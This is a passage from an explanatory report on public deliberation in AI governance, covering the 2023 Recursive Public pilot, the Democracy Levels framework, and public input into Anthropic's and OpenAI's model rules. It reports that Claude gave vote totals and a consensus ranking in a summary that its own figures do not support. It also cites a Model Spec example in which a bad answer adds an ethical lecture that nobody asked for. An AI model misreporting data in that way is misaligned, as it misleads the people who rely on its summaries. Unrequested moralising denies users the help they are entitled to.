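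Every statement on the map had passed the 75 per cent test. The team described three clusters as "notably more divisive": geopolitics, democratisation and security, and international governance. Given the filter, "divisive" can only mean that fewer statements in those clusters reached the higher bar of 90 per cent with at least ten votes. Any real controversies were among the 139 statements that the team had removed. The pilot's design sends contentious issues to a deep dive, so a map for that purpose should include the statements that divide people.

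The size of a cluster is also a poor measure of how many people care about its topic. Environmental concerns fill three of the nine clusters and part of a fourth. That could reflect broad concern, or a few committed participants who each wrote many statements. Counting the different authors in each cluster would help show which.

### The Claude summary of the youth deep dive

The team also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise the youth deep dive. Claude sorted the statements into three themes and gave each a total:

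| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

These totals can't be sums of votes, because no theme has more than 104 disagreements, while the statement about following laws that disregard human rights drew 195 and the one about women's rights drew 207. They can't be counts of people or averages per statement either, because the first theme's figures add up to 367 and only 327 people took part. The model may have made the numbers up, or combined votes by an unrecorded method.

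The ranking is doubtful too. Claude wrote that universal principles had "the most consensus", but by its own figures 77 per cent agreed with that theme and 93 per cent agreed with careful regulation. The human analysts had seen the cohort as split roughly in half between universal principles and local adaptation. Devine and colleagues nonetheless reported "strong alignment" between the human and AI summaries, without giving a measure of it. The number of statements is also unclear. The team gives 51 in its main findings but 59 when introducing the Claude summary. It says 54 of the 59 received at least ten votes, which matches the total across the three themes.

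This would matter little in a rough internal draft, but in a process chain the next group receives the summary. A group told that universal principles had won the most support would start its discussion from a different premise than one told that opinion was evenly split. Claude also suggested three "possible paths forward", including tiered regulation with room for national discretion. If organisers passed these on without saying where they came from, the next group could mistake Claude's ideas for the young people's.

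The false totals are easy to fix by having ordinary software count the votes and the language model write only the prose. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and one that can run code would be unlikely to make the same mistake today. Making sure a summary represents everyone fairly is harder.

### How faithfully newer models summarise

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated summaries. The researchers used those ratings to train an automatic judge, which scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

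Summaries were less representative of people who thought their view was unusual than of everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 on a question about how AI changes people's lives. It almost disappeared when the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of opinions, so group size doesn't explain it. Scores also stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to work from, which is a concern for summarising thousands at once. The gaps are modest, and the automatic judge only partly agreed with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), but the gaps were all in the same direction.

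Other designs can have the opposite problem. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a statement of common ground and revises it after participants criticise the draft. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion. The revisions tended to give minority views too much weight. Organisers therefore can't correct for bias with a standard adjustment and have to test the particular system they use.

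British government evaluations are more encouraging, though less so than their headline numbers suggest. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) found that the tool, working alone, detected about 75 per cent of the themes that human analysts had identified. In live consultations, where people reviewed and corrected the tool's list of themes, the original list contained 90 per cent of the final themes. The second figure is probably higher partly because the reviewers started from the tool's list.

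The same issue affects the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which tested a tool that assigns themes to consultation responses. Reviewers left the tool's choices unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, while two reviewers gave identical answers only 65 per cent of the time. The Incubator concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process. But both reviewers were correcting the tool's choices, and two people who edit the same draft often end up further from each other than either is from the draft. The corrections are more informative, because they show that the tool's main weakness was missing themes. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed.

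An organiser would also want to know whether a summary has reversed the balance of an argument. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking this by mapping which arguments support or attack each proposal in the debate and in the summary, then comparing the two maps. A summary that drops the two main objections to a proposal can make the proposal appear supported rather than opposed, even if every remaining sentence is accurate. A person or model must still decide which arguments attack which, and the study's expert coders agreed on this only 76.6 per cent of the time.

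Participants can do some of the checking themselves. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) object to presenting an AI summary to a group as "what you said", which they say puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. They prefer a first draft that a facilitator has checked and the group can revise. Devine's team also wanted participants to confirm that the summaries were accurate. On the evidence since 2023, that step is essential, and organisers should especially ask people with unusual views what the summary missed.

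### Whether the pilot tested recursion

The pilot barely tested recursion. The public agenda exercise was supposed to supply the deep dive's question, but vTaiwan and Chatham House had already picked one from OpenAI's list and proposed to start the deliberation with it. None of the nine agenda clusters was mainly about that question's topic, local variation in AI's answers.

The proposal also promised to measure how consensus changed over time. The pilot report contains no such measure and doesn't describe any group revising its position after reading another group's results. The pilot came closest to recursion in Taiwan, where the online results set the topics for the face-to-face meeting, and 36 more people added opinions online afterwards. This connected two stages, but vTaiwan had already been linking online and face-to-face discussion for years.

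Devine and colleagues noted that the pilot lacked the decision-making end point of a usual vTaiwan process, so no decision-maker had to respond to it. They said they would need a longer run to "truly test how outputs from one process can feed into another". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a later attempt at a more continuous process. The organisation says that in 2025 it created a loop from public input to shared norms, tests of AI models, model behaviour and then new public input.

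The pilot showed that a team with a $100,000 grant could collect hundreds of proposals about AI from people in dozens of countries within a few months, find out which ones its volunteers supported, and sort them into themes that a policymaker could read. The team could also take a difficult question to two other groups and identify specific disagreements. Each stage of a process chain is therefore practical, but the pilot did not show whether connecting the stages improves the result.

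The team's longer-term plan, "automated recursion", would have software suggest the questions for each new deliberation. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit could sort and summarise a conversation of about 1,000 statements for less than a dollar in April 2025, according to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*. Jigsaw checked the results for invented content by hand and automatically.

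Mistakes are a bigger obstacle because they can build up from one summary to the next. If each summary kept 90 per cent of the themes it received and nobody restored the missing ones, 73 per cent would be left after three handovers. If each kept only 75 per cent, 42 per cent would be left. Participants may bring back a lost theme, but only if some of them remember it or think of it again.

The pilot provides a small example of how a mistake could spread. Talk to the City first labelled two clusters "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". An analyst saw that one was about the environmental costs of AI and the other about using AI to protect nature, and renamed them. An automated chain might have opened two deliberations on apparently the same subject, or merged them and lost the distinction. A person should approve each new question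 before it goes out, at least until someone has tested the software over several rounds. That would add a day or two to a process that takes weeks.

Devine and colleagues suggested a follow-up that would bring a few communities together around one concrete decision by an AI company and give them limited power over it. That would be a much better test than another broad agenda exercise, because participants could see whether their work changed the decision and respond to what the company did.

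## How public deliberation could gain power over AI decisions

OpenAI didn't have to act on the pilot's results, and the organisers didn't think better software would change that. Devine and colleagues wrote that AI governance is "also a question of politics and power". They wanted later deliberations to affect something participants care about, such as a company's decision, a regulator's priorities or a law. vTaiwan's deliberations had sometimes affected laws.

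The proposed follow-up would have limited power over one company decision and would include the company's staff alongside youth, regional and expert groups. The staff would be useful because they know what the company can build and would have to carry out whatever the groups decided. But they would also know far more about the decision than anyone else, so the organisers would have to stop them from steering it.

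### What different decision-makers need

Suppose a deliberation concludes that chatbots should not secretly try to change people's political views. A legislator would want to know exactly what to prohibit, who should be liable and which groups object. Laws are slow to change, so a legislator also needs a principle that will still make sense after the products change. A regulator already has its powers and needs something to enforce, such as a definition of covert persuasion and a test inspectors could run on a chatbot.

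A developer who writes rules for a model needs much more detail. OpenAI keeps its rules in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), each rule has a level of authority, which the model uses to resolve conflicts between instructions. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, but they can change the defaults. Pairs of sample answers show the difference between following a rule and breaking it. In one pair, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, while the bad one first raises the need to justify the business ethically.

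To shape a model's behaviour, participants would have to settle specific questions, such as whether a chatbot may write a campaign speech on request, or whether it may mention without being asked that a policy failed elsewhere. The pilot did not reach this level of detail. Its youth cohort rejected the idea that ChatGPT should follow laws that disregard human rights, but did not say what ChatGPT should do when such a law forbids an answer.

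### The Democracy Levels

Even a well-drafted rule has no effect if the company ignores it. In a paper Devine co-authored, Ovadya and colleagues describe how a company could give up some of its freedom to ignore such rules. Their Democracy Levels have six steps and begin with a unilateral authority, which is a company, regulator or other body that can make decisions in its domain without anyone else's approval. The scale is inspired by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Ovadya and colleagues use the example of a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

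| Level | Role of the democratic process | What happens to the rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The authority writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | The public process makes recommendations, and the authority interprets them and writes the rules |
| L2 | Specifies | The process writes the rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance |
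| L3 | Binds | The rules take effect unless a procedure fixed in advance finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A set condition, such as the planned release of a new model, triggers a new binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes start |

The step from L1 to L2 may matter more than it looks. At L1, a company can publicly accept a recommendation and then interpret it in a way that changes nothing. At L2, the company can still refuse, but it has to reject a specific text by a known method, and if it does nothing, the public's version takes effect.

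One authority can use different levels for different decisions. The authors imagine a company that puts the release of new models at L2 and its model's rules at L4. A binding decision can also expire after a set time, such as two years, or when a model passes a particular benchmark. The Recursive Public model has no rule for reopening questions, and either limit would supply one.

A process can reach a high level without being democratic. The authors place the regular, binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at L4, although Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. The board's opinions on wider policy don't bind Meta, so they count only as L1.

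### Tests of quality

Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a deliberative process separately from its power, using thirteen tests in three groups. Process quality covers whether the participants represent the population, know enough, have time to think, produce something usable, can withstand manipulation, and leave a record that outsiders can follow. Delegation covers whether the authority has fitted the process into its work, promised to honour the result, and found a technical or legal way to bind itself. Trust covers whether people outside the process know about it, are willing to join it, accept its legitimacy, and have watchdogs that can hold the authority to its word.

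The authors warn that moving up the levels with a weak process could bind an authority to a bad decision. The pilot shows how this might happen. At L1, someone at OpenAI could have noticed the mistakes in Claude's summary of the youth deep dive and ignored the summary. At L3, the company might have had to write the summary, mistakes included, into a model.

A company that wants to keep its power could also use this warning as an excuse for delay, since no process will do well on all thirteen tests and the company can always ask for one more improvement. The paper suggests that advocacy groups as well as authorities use the tests. That would help, but it would help more if the company said beforehand what result would be good enough.

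### Where continuity fits on the scale

By these definitions the 2023 pilot was at L1, since OpenAI started it and was free to ignore the answers. Even L1 is a slightly generous rating, because the answers were not tied to any particular decision.

Continuity and power are separate, and the Recursive Public model mostly provides continuity. A process chain could run at L1 for ten years, with every round building on the last, without ever obliging anyone to do anything. A company could also hold only one binding deliberation.

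L4 could join the two. Suppose the AI companion company had promised that any new way for the companion to contact people would start a binding deliberation. It could not then have skipped the November review when it added voice calls, or called a review in June because it hoped for a better answer. The organisers would still have to hand over the earlier snapshots, since L4 does not require a new group to learn what the last one decided.

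The Democracy Levels paper comes close to this argument in its tool for choosing a level. It lists rapidly changing conditions as a difficulty for democratic processes, but adds that repeating or adaptive systems at L4 or L5 may counteract this difficulty.

L4 depends on a list of triggers that someone must write in advance. The companion company would probably not have listed products that imitate a dead relative's voice. At L5, democratic bodies would control the list and could add that issue themselves, which is the agenda-setting power Devine's team asked for. These bodies would also need checks on each other, so one might propose topics while a separate group chosen by lot decided them.

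### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the team collected the principles on Polis, combined them into a "constitution" in ordinary language, and fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) to follow that constitution. Because this training works from written principles, public input is unusually easy to use in it.

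Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly changed the principles and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the clauses to train a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise was "arguably" L1, because Anthropic hadn't fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject what the participants produced. If it had, the exercise could have been L2, and with a binding promise to adopt the result it could have been L3. The participants, software and training could have stayed the same, and only the commitment Anthropic made before it saw the answers would have changed.

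### Public input into OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team in early 2024. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that the team grew out of the grant programme that had funded the pilot and would build a system for collecting public input and "encoding" it into OpenAI's products. By early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader input in future.

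OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

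The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on which of two answers was better, random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because of that training and not because the Spec matched their views. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which two participants agreed with each other.

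OpenAI tried two ways of turning the participants' rankings into changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed new wording. In the other, a reasoning model looked for disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to the rankings. The researcher saw that participants in one conversation would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. They adopted some, deferred some and rejected others.

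This exercise was also L1, because OpenAI's staff had the final say on every change. Participants judged answers alone, without deliberating together or having to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they meant, which it lists among the study's limitations. Devine's team had wanted participants to make that check.

OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher it would sit in the Spec's hierarchy. So public input counts most for defaults, which users can often change, and least for hard rules, which they can't. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects third parties and when people can't easily opt out. By that standard, the public has the least say over the rules where its claim is strongest. OpenAI does have a reason for caution, because many of the hard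 rules guard against catastrophic or physical harm, where a mistake would do the most damage.

In March 2026 OpenAI explained how it revises the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, public feedback is another source of changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The Spec usually describes behaviour no more than three months ahead, which leaves too little time for a long citizens' assembly. A standing panel that could answer a narrow question in two weeks would fit that schedule much better. This is probably the best practical argument for Devine's model inside an AI company.

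On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules and asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck.

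An invitation to comment on a published document is still L1. The new structure may also make public influence harder to trace. Almost anyone would agree that an AI should show care, but the difficult decisions come when care conflicts with human agency. The more the Spec relies on the model's judgment, the more OpenAI settles those conflicts in training, where outsiders can't see them.

### The case for contestation

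Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, think companies rely too much on consensus. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and will continue to as they find new uses for AI. So deliberation should be paired with contestation, the ability to challenge a decision from outside the process that produced it.

A company that runs its own deliberation usually chooses the participants, sets the question and judges which recommendations are feasible. It can leave out whatever threatens its business and present agreement on the rest as the will of the public. Even in an honest process, a majority may not recognise a form of harassment that only a minority experiences, although everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment.

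Research on company practice partly supports this suspicion. Cohen and Suzor quote a 2023 interview study by Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It found that commercial labs tended towards "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations" and seldom involved the public in defining the problem. A review by Delgado and colleagues from the same year found that consultation often dealt with separate parts of a system, such as its user interface.

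OpenAI's 2025 exercise fits this description fairly well, since the company chose the prompts and each person reviewed no more than 20. The harsher charge that participation is just public relations fits less well, because OpenAI agreed to change its rules, published the data and explained why it had rejected some proposals.

Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for contestation. People must be able to organise, which takes money, time and a recognised way to bring a complaint. Power must be divided, so that a company doesn't judge complaints against itself. Challengers also need information from independent sources, such as outside audits. If an audit then showed that an AI companion pressures lonely people to keep talking, a group of its users could take the evidence, without an invitation from the company, to a body that could order a change.

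Contestation would matter more if deliberation became binding, because a company at L3 can respond to complaints about a rule that harms a minority by saying the public chose it, while a company at L1 has to take responsibility for the rule. The Democracy Levels tests cover whether outside watchdogs exist, but this gives the people harmed no right to object. One way to give them that right would be to let a petition from affected users trigger an L4 process. The lasting groups that Farrell and Han want could then start a deliberation directly, and would have a reason to stay together until the company had carried out the result.

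### Objections to sharing power at all

Some critics would rather governments simply regulated AI companies. Ovadya and colleagues agree that regulation is crucial, but reply that companies understand their own systems better and can act sooner, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons to want public input inside companies as well as governments, but they don't show that a voluntary process would survive once it threatened a company's income. A law requiring companies to keep their commitments would help, so both approaches are needed.

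Others say that companies should serve their shareholders, because the pursuit of profit benefits society. The authors answer that this works only if companies bear the costs they impose on other people, which usually takes government action. They add that public trust is valuable to shareholders too. The point about trust should persuade an executive to accept a cheap change, but it is less likely to persuade one who is asked by the public to drop a profitable feature. The test of whether a company can legally bind itself is therefore especially important.

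The objection about speed is partly right. The authors concede that democratic systems can be very slow, but they think investing in better methods can make them faster, and that better decisions might even speed up innovation. The pilot shows that deliberating quickly is easy, but its youth deep dive lasted only two days, and no company could safely have bound itself to the result. In emergencies, the authors' tool favours a lower level.

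### AI agents that stand in for the public

Weinberg's 2026 work on institutional capacity moved part of this dispute from how to collect enough opinions to how institutions can respond to them. Other researchers are asking whether AI could take over some of the public's work. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned people's preferences about AI answers into explicit scoring guides, and the scores predicted human rankings not used to make the guides. A company could use guides like these to check a new model against the public's recorded values without consulting anyone again. It is an advantage that outsiders could inspect the guides, but the guides would go out of date for the reasons Devine gives.

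Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a more active substitute, an AI agent that interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. The study's 746 participants, recruited to match the US population on several characteristics, tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. On average, they rated joining a discussion with AI agents 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy 6.1.

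Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, which matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for participants' final comparison of the three processes and 40 per cent for their ratings during the discussions. On fairness, the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap. Nobody in the study deliberated with other humans, so it can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

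Agents would suit a continuous process in some ways. They could join every round without getting tired, and a company might let them discuss confidential information that it couldn't show to the public. But the person an agent represents would then have no way to check how well the agent had used that information.

Agents also create a new kind of inequality. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, people got results closer to their preferences if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Anyone who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, would have more than an equal share of power. In the study with humans, 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

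Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. In a process chain, agents could follow the many small decisions that nobody has time to read about and flag those their users would probably oppose. People would then deliberate on the flagged decisions. Under an L4 commitment, the company would have to hold that deliberation once enough agents had raised the same objection. Someone would need to check that the objections came from different people and not from one person with many agents.
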